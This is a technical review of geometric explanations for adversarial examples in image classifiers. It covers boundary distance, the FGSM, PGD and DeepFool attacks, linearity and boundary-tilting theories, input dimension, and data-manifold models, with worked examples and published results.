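# Geometric explanations of adversarial examples and the number of steps needed to cross a decision boundary

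## Inputs, decision boundaries and what counts as a step

An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a machine-learning classifier gives it a different label. Most of the research concerns images. In one early demonstration, a network labelled a set of photographs correctly but labelled every altered copy "ostrich". Geometric explanations treat each input as a point in a space of many dimensions and each class as a region of that space. The alteration moves the point across the decision boundary between two regions, and the puzzle is why that boundary is so close to a point that any person would place firmly in its original class.

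Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace attacks on classifiers to 2004, when researchers first fooled linear spam filters by editing messages. Two papers from 2013 started the current line of work. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, followed the slope of a classifier's score to push handwritten digits and malicious PDF files across the decision boundary. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same to deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They succeeded on every image they tried, and later researchers agree that small adversarial perturbations exist for nearly every input to a standard image classifier. On a small network for handwritten digits, they also found that the direction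 of a change mattered far more than its size. Chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with pixels running from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors.

### Images as points, classes as regions

A grey image of h by w pixels is a list of hw numbers, and a colour image is a list of 3hw, one each for red, green and blue. The list is a point in a space with one axis per number. The length of the list is the input dimension, written d. Three image collections recur in this literature:

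- MNIST, handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels: d = 784.
- CIFAR-10, small colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: d = 3,072.
- ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels: d = 150,528.

A classifier is a set of score functions f₁, f₂ and so on, one per class. Each takes an input x and returns a number, and the label is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie. A tie between two lower-scoring classes does not count, since crossing it does not change the label. With two classes, the single function f = f₁ − f₂ is enough. It is positive where the label is class 1, negative where the label is class 2, and zero on the boundary.

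In *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) define the boundary as the set of points that have differently labelled inputs arbitrarily close to them, a definition that doesn't mention scores. They note that for a two-class network with smooth internal functions, this set is almost always a surface of d − 1 dimensions. The equation f(x) = 0 removes one degree of freedom, so exactly one direction is perpendicular to the boundary at any point on it, even in 150,528 dimensions.

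### Three sizes for one change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change r, added to the input x and chosen to change the label. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list three common measures of its size. For example, the change to a four-pixel image might be r = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- Its L0 size is 2, the number of coordinates it alters.
- Its L2 size is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, its Euclidean length.
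- Its L∞ size is 0.4, the largest change to any one coordinate.

The three measures can differ greatly when d is large. Adding 0.01 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and adding 0.28 to a single pixel both give an L2 size of 0.28, but their L0 sizes are 784 and 1. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels rather than altered colour values, so their L0 figures can be as low as a third of the number of coordinates changed. They also concede that none of the three measures perfectly captures what people perceive.

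### The distance to the boundary

The boundary distance of an input is the length of the shortest change that takes it to the decision boundary, in a stated norm. For a flat boundary a short derivation gives it exactly. Write f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a fixed list of d weights. The gradient ∇f(x), the list of rates at which f changes with each coordinate, then equals w everywhere. A change r reaches the boundary when f(x + r) = 0, which means w·r = −f(x). A dot product can never exceed the product of the two lengths, so |f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖r‖, and no change with an L2 size below

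|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

can reach the boundary. One change has exactly that length: r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖², which runs straight along the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extend the formula to many classes. They take the difference between the winning score and each rival's, divide it by the length of that difference's gradient, and keep the smallest result.

Let f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 and start from the two-pixel image (0.7, 0.6). There f = 2.1 + 2.4 − 2.5 = 2, and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The Euclidean distance to the boundary f = 0 is therefore 2/5 = 0.4. The shortest change is (−0.24, −0.32), which lands on (0.46, 0.28), where f is zero. In L∞ the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance is 2/7, or about 0.29, and the shortest change lowers both pixels by that amount. If an attacker can change only one pixel, the smallest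 change that reaches the boundary is lowering the second by 0.5.

When f is not linear, its gradient varies and the formula gives only an estimate of the distance to the boundary. For example, the score f(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 has a circle of radius 1 as its boundary. The formula gives a distance of 0.75 from points at radius 2 and radius 0.5, but the true distances are 1 and 0.5. The score ‖x‖ − 1 has the same boundary, and the formula is exact for it everywhere except at the centre. The error therefore depends on how the score changes between the point and the boundary, as well as on the boundary's curvature (how fast it bends away from a flat plane). The estimate can be improved by repeating it from each new position. Starting from radius 2, the successive positions are at radius 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003. The DeepFool attack repeats the estimate on a network until the label changes, but it does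 not guarantee the smallest change to the input.

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) tested the single estimate on a 12-layer classifier of ships and planes from CIFAR-10, comparing it with the distance to the nearest boundary point found by numerical search. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for images farther away. The gradient's direction was much more reliable than the estimated length. Moving along it until the label changed gave, on average, 1.06 times the true distance, although for 7% of the images the path left the range of legal pixel values first. Their network had smooth activation functions and took 200 summary coefficients per image as its input, so the exact factors may not apply to other networks. Burfitt and colleagues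 (2026) found a different problem in networks trained long past their best test performance. At points far from the boundary, the gradient of the training loss was often so small that the computer returned zero, which leaves an attack that follows this gradient with no direction.

### The surface on which the data lie

An image made of 784 random pixel values looks like static and almost never like a digit. Natural images occupy very little of the space of possible images, so several geometric models assume that natural inputs lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Its dimension is written k, and its codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off it. A sheet of paper in a room has k = 2 and d = 3, so its codimension is 1. Pictures of one object on a turntable, in fixed light, trace out a curve, so k = 1 and the codimension at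 MNIST's resolution is 783. The decision boundary is also a surface, and its codimension is always 1.

An on-manifold change moves an input along the surface, as when the object on the turntable rotates a little. An off-manifold change is perpendicular to the surface and adds a pattern that no camera would have recorded. Nobody has an equation for the manifold of real photographs, so k can only be estimated for them. Some experimenters avoid this problem by making their own images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses an image generator whose hidden settings can be varied smoothly. Every change of the settings produces another genuine image, so an attack on the settings never leaves the manifold. The generator also supplies the correct label at each point.

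### One step, many steps, and training against them

The attacks in later sections follow the gradient of the loss J(x, y), the quantity that training drives down. It is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

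The sign function replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, ε. The change has an L∞ size of ε and an L0 size usually close to d. For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most damaging change of its L∞ size. For a nonlinear classifier, it is only a guess at the most damaging change, and a successful FGSM attack shows only that the L∞ distance to the boundary is at most ε. The distance may be much smaller.

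Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one long move by many short ones, with a fresh gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)) )

α is the length of one gradient step, and Π is a projection that moves any coordinate more than ε from its original value back within that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the limit and call the procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), now its usual name. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 algorithm had already combined short gradient steps with a projection, under a different norm.

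Both rules as written are untargeted, since any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label t, so it instead subtracts the sign of ∇ₓJ(x, t) to make t more probable. A targeted perturbation can never be shorter than the shortest untargeted one, and it may have to be longer because the nearest boundary may belong to another class.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to move the boundary away from the data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each training image and the loss on its FGSM-altered copy. Mądry and colleagues stated the aim as a problem with two layers:

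minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for any change within the size limit. In practice PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary training update then lowers the loss at the point PGD has reached.

### Four things that "number of steps" can mean

The number of **gradient steps taken** depends on the step length. In the earlier two-pixel image, f starts at 2, and one sign step of length α lowers it by 7α. With the same starting point, boundary and direction, the crossing takes 29 steps at α = 0.01, 3 steps at α = 0.1 and 1 step at α = 0.3. In general, a sign step moves no coordinate by more than α, so the number of steps needed is at least the L∞ boundary distance divided by α, and more if the path bends.

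Published step counts reflect the chosen step size and the limit on the total change. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one grey level out of 255 per step and chose enough steps for the attack to reach the edge of the allowed region, which meant 10 steps for a limit of 8. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with a limit of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 7 steps of 2 grey levels when training on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8. The counts of 40 and 7 therefore don't show that the boundary lies farther away on MNIST. Biggio and colleagues showed a digit after 500 iterations, which is their limit of 5,000 grey levels in total divided by 10 per iteration. Step size also affects the count for attacks that use no gradients. *Boundary on the Table* (2025), which attacks classifiers of tabular data, found that longer steps generally meant fewer iterations before every attack on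 a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) had succeeded.

When the step length is fixed, the number of steps gives some information about an example's distance from the decision boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the number of fixed-length PGD steps taken before the predicted label changes as a proxy for this distance. The proxy can fail, as an example in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows. Plain PGD stalled at about step 14 of the 50 allowed, which made the input look robust, but a version with momentum and a searched step length crossed the boundary at step 15. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps in 2015, but it computes a new length for each step, so its count can't be compared directly with PGD's.

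The **number of coordinates changed**, or L0 size, can be larger or smaller than the number of gradient steps. One FGSM step alters nearly every pixel. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, however, the features were keyword counts, and the attack kept adding the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached a ceiling. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier, and even ten additions could change only one coordinate.

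The number of steps can mean the number of mutually perpendicular directions that an attacker who does not know the gradient needs in a limited set before some combination of them reaches the boundary within the size limit. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, a straight line at angle θ to the perpendicular meets it after D / cos θ. An attacker who knows the perpendicular needs only that direction. A random direction is nearly useless in high dimensions because its cosine is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. On MNIST, this multiplies the distance by roughly 28, which is consistent with the noise found to be harmless in 2013. The gradient is not the only way across a curved boundary, and Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against it.

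**Queries to the model.** A query is one input submitted to the model for an answer. An attacker with full access to a network can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass. An attacker who sees only the scores could estimate it by changing each coordinate slightly in turn. This takes d + 1 queries per gradient step, where d is the number of input coordinates, or 785 queries for an MNIST digit and 150,529 for an ImageNet photograph. Some attackers see only the final label, and *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes two attacks for that case. Boundary Attack keeps the image misclassified while moving it along the decision boundary towards the original. HopSkipJump estimates the perpendicular to the boundary from random samples and combines this estimate with a binary search. Both work from an image that is already misclassified, so their query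 counts measure how many queries it takes to get close to the original, not how many it takes to cross the boundary.

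## The linear explanation: many tiny changes add up in one step

Szegedy and colleagues, who reported the discovery of adversarial examples in 2013, also gave the first explanation of why the boundary lies so near. They suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of the input space. These pockets have such low probability that test images almost never land in one, but they are so densely scattered that one lies close to every test image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is practically never rational, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as one likes.

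Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy with rational numbers into a classifier that labels irrational numbers by their sign and rational numbers by the opposite sign. It makes no errors on randomly drawn numbers, although there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to each one. The analogy does not explain why training would produce such a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues pointed to the strong nonlinearity of deep networks and left the question to future research.

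Their own data were already evidence against pockets. They had also attacked linear classifiers of MNIST digits, which compute each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels, so the boundary between two classes is flat and has no pockets. Changes of 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel (root mean square) still reduced the accuracy of these classifiers to 0%. For two nonlinear networks, changes of 0.058 and 0.065 did the same. Changes also transferred between networks, although a second network should not have pockets in the same places if they were accidents of the first network's training. Changes computed against a network trained on one half of the MNIST images, scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, caused a 43% error rate in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

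### Why tiny changes add up

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replied that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts from a single linear score w·x and an attacker who may change each coordinate by at most ε. The score after a change r is

w·(x + r) = w·x + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

Each term wᵢrᵢ can be at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when rᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). The largest possible shift is therefore

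ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε m d

where m is the average absolute weight. The L∞ size of the change is ε whatever the input dimension, but the shift grows with d.

With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the shift is 0.78 for an MNIST digit (d = 784) and 150.5 for an ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528). Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have equal magnitude, the typical shift from random changes is smaller by a factor of √d, which is 28 for the digit and 388 for the photograph.

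The argument depends on measuring changes in L∞. The Euclidean length of the same change is ε√d, which rises from 0.28 to 3.9 as the dimension d grows. Goodfellow and colleagues justified L∞ by the precision of digital images, which usually store 8 bits per pixel and discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not react to a change that small in any one pixel, but a weighted sum adds up the changes across all pixels. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still presents this calculation as the cleanest explanation of adversarial examples.

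Deep networks are not linear, but their designers make them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. For example, the popular ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so it consists of two linear pieces. If the score stays close to linear between an image and the boundary, one gradient step should be enough to cross the boundary. FGSM relies on this prediction and attacks with a single step.

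### One gradient step on ordinarily trained networks

Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results in 2014 for classifiers trained without adversarial examples. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier | Data | ε | Errors after one FGSM step | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
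| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

One step was enough for most images, but the steps were long. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, and on an MNIST digit it gives a Euclidean length of 7. The change is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 ε is a fifth of the standard deviation of the rescaled pixels, which is about 0.5. At these sizes, a high error rate shows that the direction is good but is weak evidence of how near the boundary is. Later attackers found networks on which one step fails.

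Two further experiments bear more directly on linearity. In the first, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one digit along the FGSM direction and plotted all ten class scores. The scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. In the second, they made adversarial examples against a maxout network and tested them on a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored centre. When the linear classifier also made an error, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network. The maxout network's errors therefore have a good deal in common with those of a linear classifier trained on the same digits. Averaging several networks does not remove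 the problem either, since an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

### DeepFool: repeating the linear estimate

FGSM fixes the step length in advance, while DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2015) sets it from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. In each round, DeepFool treats the class scores as linear and moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, repeating until the label changes. It then multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image just past the boundary. For two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Each round is one gradient step, but with many classes it needs a gradient for every rival class.

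On networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, DeepFool changed the label in fewer than three rounds. The next table gives the average perturbation sizes for DeepFool and FGSM, each as a fraction of the image's size in the same norm. It has no L∞ figures for ImageNet.

| Network and data | L2, DeepFool | L2, FGSM | L∞, DeepFool | L∞, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
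| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.015 | 0.028 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | – |

In L2, FGSM's changes were about 3.5 to 25 times as large. Much of that gap comes from the choice of norm, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, and changing pixels that hardly affect the output still adds to the L2 size. In L∞, the norm FGSM is designed for, the factor was only 1.9 to 3. Even this factor overstates the weakness of FGSM's direction, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave all images the same ε, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them, so most images received a larger change than they needed.

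We would expect a count below three if the score is close to linear, since on an exactly linear score the first jump lands on the boundary. But the count is only a rough measure of flatness, because Newton's method corrects its errors very quickly. In the earlier example of a circular boundary, three jumps came within 0.0003 of the circle, and with the score ‖x‖ − 1 a single jump landed exactly on it. So a small count shows that the score falls fairly steadily along the path, but not that the boundary is a flat plane.

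### How straight the path is in trained networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested whether networks are linear between an image and its FGSM-altered copy. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, and their algorithm finds every point where a straight line passes from one region into the next. The line from the original image to the altered one crossed many regions, more than a line of equal length in a random direction. Along the line, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average.

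Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false. Their result rules out the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial copy share one linear region, and it makes the first gradient a poor guide to how much the score will change. But FGSM doesn't require a shared region or an accurate estimate of that change. The label flips as long as the gradients along the path keep pointing, on balance, away from the correct class. For example, a gradient that triples in length without turning has changed by 200%, yet the attack crosses the boundary sooner. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's measurements, also from 2019, fit this reading because the gradient's direction was reliable and the estimated length was not.

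The linear approximation works well for much smaller changes. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with defenses of several kinds and strengths, then attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of the loss gradient predicted the attack's success almost perfectly, regardless of the training method. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that adversarially trained networks were almost linear over distances typical of an attack, though less so in adversarial directions, where small deviations accumulated.

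### Whether larger images bring the boundary nearer

The shift εmd grows with the input dimension only if the weights keep their size, and this growth matters only if the original score grows more slowly. Tanay and Griffin made the second point. If every pixel is copied c times and each copy keeps the original pixel's weight, both w·x and the largest shift become c times as large. Their ratio, which determines whether the label changes, stays the same.

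They tried this with a linear classifier of 3s and 7s, enlarging the MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and adding slight noise. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits required a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, even though the larger images had about fifty times as many pixels.

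Simon-Gabriel and colleagues worked on the other condition, the size of the weights. Engineers usually draw a network's initial weights with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals neither fade nor explode from layer to layer. With d inputs a typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the largest shift is

ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

At ε = 0.01, this gives 0.28 for an MNIST digit and 3.9 for an ImageNet photograph, a 14-fold increase compared with 192-fold in the original argument. The score w·x stays about the same size at every d because random weights do not line up with the image, so the L∞ distance to the boundary still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

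They proved that the same growth holds in deep ReLU networks before training. The sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, which FGSM exploits, grows as √d. The number and arrangement of layers hardly matter, whether fully connected or convolutional, but the proof does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Smaller initial weights would shrink the gradient, but in a deep network they would also make the signal vanish and prevent training. For random convolutional networks with smooth activations, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, have since proved that a single gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d changes the label.

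Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how training affects this growth by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per edge, copying pixels to fill the space, and training similar networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. The gradient still grew in proportion to √d, an eight-fold increase over this range, and the networks became easier to attack, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Increasing the strength of adversarial training with PGD weakened the dependence on dimension and removed it at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

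Tanay and Griffin had expected copying pixels to have no effect. The disagreement probably arises because the classifiers weight the copies differently. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier penalised the squared length of w, which favours equal weights on identical pixels. A network starts with unequal random weights on the copies, and training does little to even them out because the copies always match in the training images. An attacker can exploit the remaining differences by changing the copies separately. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did find that gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, with a gap that widened as √d. They suggested that networks tend to revert to their initial gradients away from the training data.

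A higher-resolution photograph contains more detail, unlike an image enlarged by copying pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore started with large images and shrank them to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks to recognise vegetable seeds, dishes of food, or the AI generator that made a picture. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this figure fell about 6-fold from the smallest images to the largest for food, and more than 20-fold for the AI-generated pictures.

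If the gradient follows the √d rule and the gap between the top two scores does not change, the mean squared change should fall as 1/d, or 39-fold over this range. For undefended networks on the food and AI-generated pictures, it fell by 6.5-fold to about 130-fold, so the rule predicts the direction correctly but the amount only roughly. One type of classifier resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, yet it also became easier to fool as the original pictures grew, so the number of inputs to the network's first layer cannot be the whole cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much is due to the data and how much to the networks' architecture.

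Architecture may matter more than the 2018 theorems suggest. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, 2026) studies normalization layers, which rescale signals to a standard range and are used in most modern image networks. With these layers, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change can grow exponentially with depth, even when all activations are linear and no weight matrix can lengthen a signal. This is a worst case over all inputs, whereas the √d rule describes typical gradients, so both can hold for the same network.

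### Why training settles on vulnerable weights

Linearity and high dimension together are not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample from images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images ignored the left half and gave all 5,000 pixels on the right a weight of about 1. Its score is near 0 for black and 5,000 for white, so the boundary lies at 2,500. Changing every pixel by ε shifts the score by 5,000ε, a large amount, but reaching the boundary still takes ε = 0.5. That change turns the right half grey, and a person would also hesitate to classify the image. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the tilt of the boundary matters more than the dimension.

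The toy problem has one strong signal, but when a problem has many weak signals instead, the most accurate weights can be vulnerable to attack. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) showed this in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* for a model that predicts a number y from m features. Each feature equals y/√m plus noise of typical size 1/√m. The best predictor gives every feature a weight of 1/√m, so the noise averages out and the mean squared error is 1/m. But an attacker who shifts every feature by δ moves the prediction by δ√m. With 10,000 features, the mean squared error without an attack is 0.0001, while a shift of 0.01 per feature moves the prediction by 1, as much as y typically varies.

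The damage also depends on scale. With 10,000 features, each has a typical size of only about 0.014, so a shift of 0.01 is not small by comparison. If the attacker's limit shrank along with the features, the damage would stay constant. Ribeiro and Schön stress that different scalings give quite different results.

The usual preference for weights with a small L2 norm adds to the problem. For a given L2 norm, the sum of absolute weights is greatest when all the weights have equal magnitude, and that sum determines how far an L∞ attack of a given size can shift the output. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021) traces vulnerability to the same preference, because choosing the shortest w that fits the training data can combine features into one that is informative but not robust. The same choice can help against L2 attacks. In one of Ribeiro and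 Schön's simulations, adding features lowered both the ordinary error and the error under L2 attack, while the error under L∞ attack kept rising. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) gives a bound for the unfavourable combination of L2-minimising training and an L∞ attack, and the bound grows as the square root of the number of features.

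## Tilted boundaries and data that fill few dimensions

Tanay and Griffin rejected the linear explanation. They argued instead that the boundary lies close to the data because it tilts along directions in which the data barely vary. The corner pixels of an MNIST digit, for example, are black in nearly every image, so a classifier's accuracy hardly depends on how it weights them. Its boundary can tilt along those directions until it lies very close to the data and still separate the classes.

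### A tilted boundary in two dimensions

The half-noise images of the previous section have 10,000 coordinates, yet small changes cannot fool a linear classifier trained on them. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, describe a classifier that small changes can fool even though its images have only two coordinates. Tanay, in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, concludes that high dimension is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for adversarial examples.

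A two-dimensional example shows the mechanism. Let class A fill the horizontal axis from −1.5 to −0.5 and class B fill it from 0.5 to 1.5, so the class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Every line through the origin except the horizontal axis separates the classes perfectly. Let θ be the angle between the perpendicular to the boundary and the line joining the means.

| θ | L2 distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Shortest change |
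|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| 60° | 0.5 | (−0.25, −0.43) |
| 85° | 0.087 | (−0.008, −0.087) |
| 89° | 0.017 | (−0.0003, −0.017) |

When the boundary is tilted by 85°, it is less than one-eleventh as far from the inputs as it is at 0°. The smallest change that moves an input across it is almost entirely in the second coordinate, which is zero for every input in both classes.

The same relation holds in any number of dimensions. Write the boundary as ŵ·x + b = 0, where ŵ has length 1, so that the left side is the signed distance from x to the boundary. Let i and j be the means of two equally large classes. The average distance, counted as positive on the correct side and negative on the wrong side, is

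½(ŵ·j + b) − ½(ŵ·i + b) = ½ ŵ·(j − i) = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

The offset b cancels out of the average distance, and the input dimension does not appear in it. This distance is greatest when the boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the means, and it falls to zero as θ approaches a right angle. The tilt does not change the number of gradient steps if the attacker can choose the step length, but if the step length is fixed, the number falls roughly in proportion to cos θ.

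If the data vary a little in the tilting direction, tilting the boundary reduces accuracy, but the loss can be tiny. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect for normally distributed data whose variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs. If the tilting direction is also perpendicular to the line joining the class means, the same tilt reduces the average distance from inputs to the boundary by a factor of 6.3.

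### Overfitting and the MNIST experiment

Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. When a few training images are hard to classify, a linear classifier can often still fit them by tilting toward low-variance directions, where those images differ from the others by chance. They created this situation by replacing 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that seeks the widest gap between the classes. The SVM's boundary tilted by about 3° when it could misclassify some training images and by 87° when it had to fit them all. In the second case, a barely perceptible, noise-like perturbation changed the label. The input dimension was 10,000 in both cases.

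L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the weights, limits the tilt. For an image at distance D on the correct side of the boundary, the SVM's training loss is max(0, 1 − ‖w‖D). If ‖w‖ is large, most correctly classified images have zero loss, so training mainly reduces the loss on misclassified images. If ‖w‖ is small enough, every image has a positive loss, and the average loss is 1 minus ‖w‖ times the average distance. For a given ‖w‖, the loss is then lowest when the average distance is greatest, which happens at θ = 0.

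In 2016 they tested this by training SVMs on the 3s and 7s of MNIST at seven regularisation strengths. The tilt was about 4° at the strongest setting and 83° at the weakest, which by the formula above brings the boundary about eight times closer on average. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. At the three weakest settings it rose again while training error approached zero, which usually indicates overfitting.

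The adversarial perturbations, which run along the weights, also looked different. The weights looked like random noise under weak regularisation and like the average 3 minus the average 7 under strong regularisation. Tanay describes the same progression for 2s and 3s, where the perturbation goes from barely perceptible and hard to interpret to a plainly visible difference between the two average digits as regularisation increases.

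This mechanism does not extend to directions in which the training images are all identical, because there is nothing to overfit there. Tanay and Griffin sorted the 783 directions perpendicular to the line joining the means by how much the training images varied along them. The overfitted weights leaned towards directions of low variance, but never into the last 145 or so, where the images did not vary at all.

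How well the remedy works also depends on how the input is scaled. With each pixel first rescaled to a standard range, the most accurate SVM had a test error of 1.2% but a tilt of about 86°. Whitening, which gives every principal direction of the data equal variance, brought the tilt to 90° within rounding, and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ altered the label. This change was so small partly because whitening had magnified rounding errors in directions with no real variance. Random noise could also fool this classifier.

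### Correct on the data manifold, wrong beside it

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers directions in which the data do not vary at all. It models each class as a manifold surrounded by a tube, the set of all points within ε of the manifold. A classifier is robust if it labels the whole tube correctly. Its accuracy on natural inputs depends only on the manifold, which has no volume in the d-dimensional input space, while the tube does have volume. A boundary can therefore separate the manifolds and still cut through the tubes. As the codimension rises, this can happen in more independent directions, and the training set has no labeled points off the manifold in any of them.

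This argument explains why the training data permit a nearby boundary, but not how near it will be. The distance depends on what the learning algorithm does where it has no data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern the best possible boundary and the number of training points needed to guarantee a good one.

The best boundary consists of points equally far from the nearest two classes, so it depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two concentric spheres. For radii of 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the best boundary in L2 is the sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both classes. By their formula, the best boundary in L∞ comes within an L2 distance of 0.098 of the inner sphere, and this gap shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. They use the result to explain why an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L∞ perturbations fell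 to 35% accuracy under L2 attacks in 2018. Other researchers had attributed the drop to overfitting.

Their sampling theorems compare two classifiers. One represents adversarial training and guarantees the correct label only inside a ball around each training point. The other is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point. As an example, suppose two flat k-dimensional sheets are a distance of 2 apart and the balls have radius 1. If a point lies ε off its sheet and its nearest training point is δ away along the sheet, the distance between them is √(ε² + δ²).

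- The ball guarantee requires this distance to be at most 1.
- The nearest-neighbour classifier requires only that no point on the other sheet is closer, so the distance can be up to 2 − ε.

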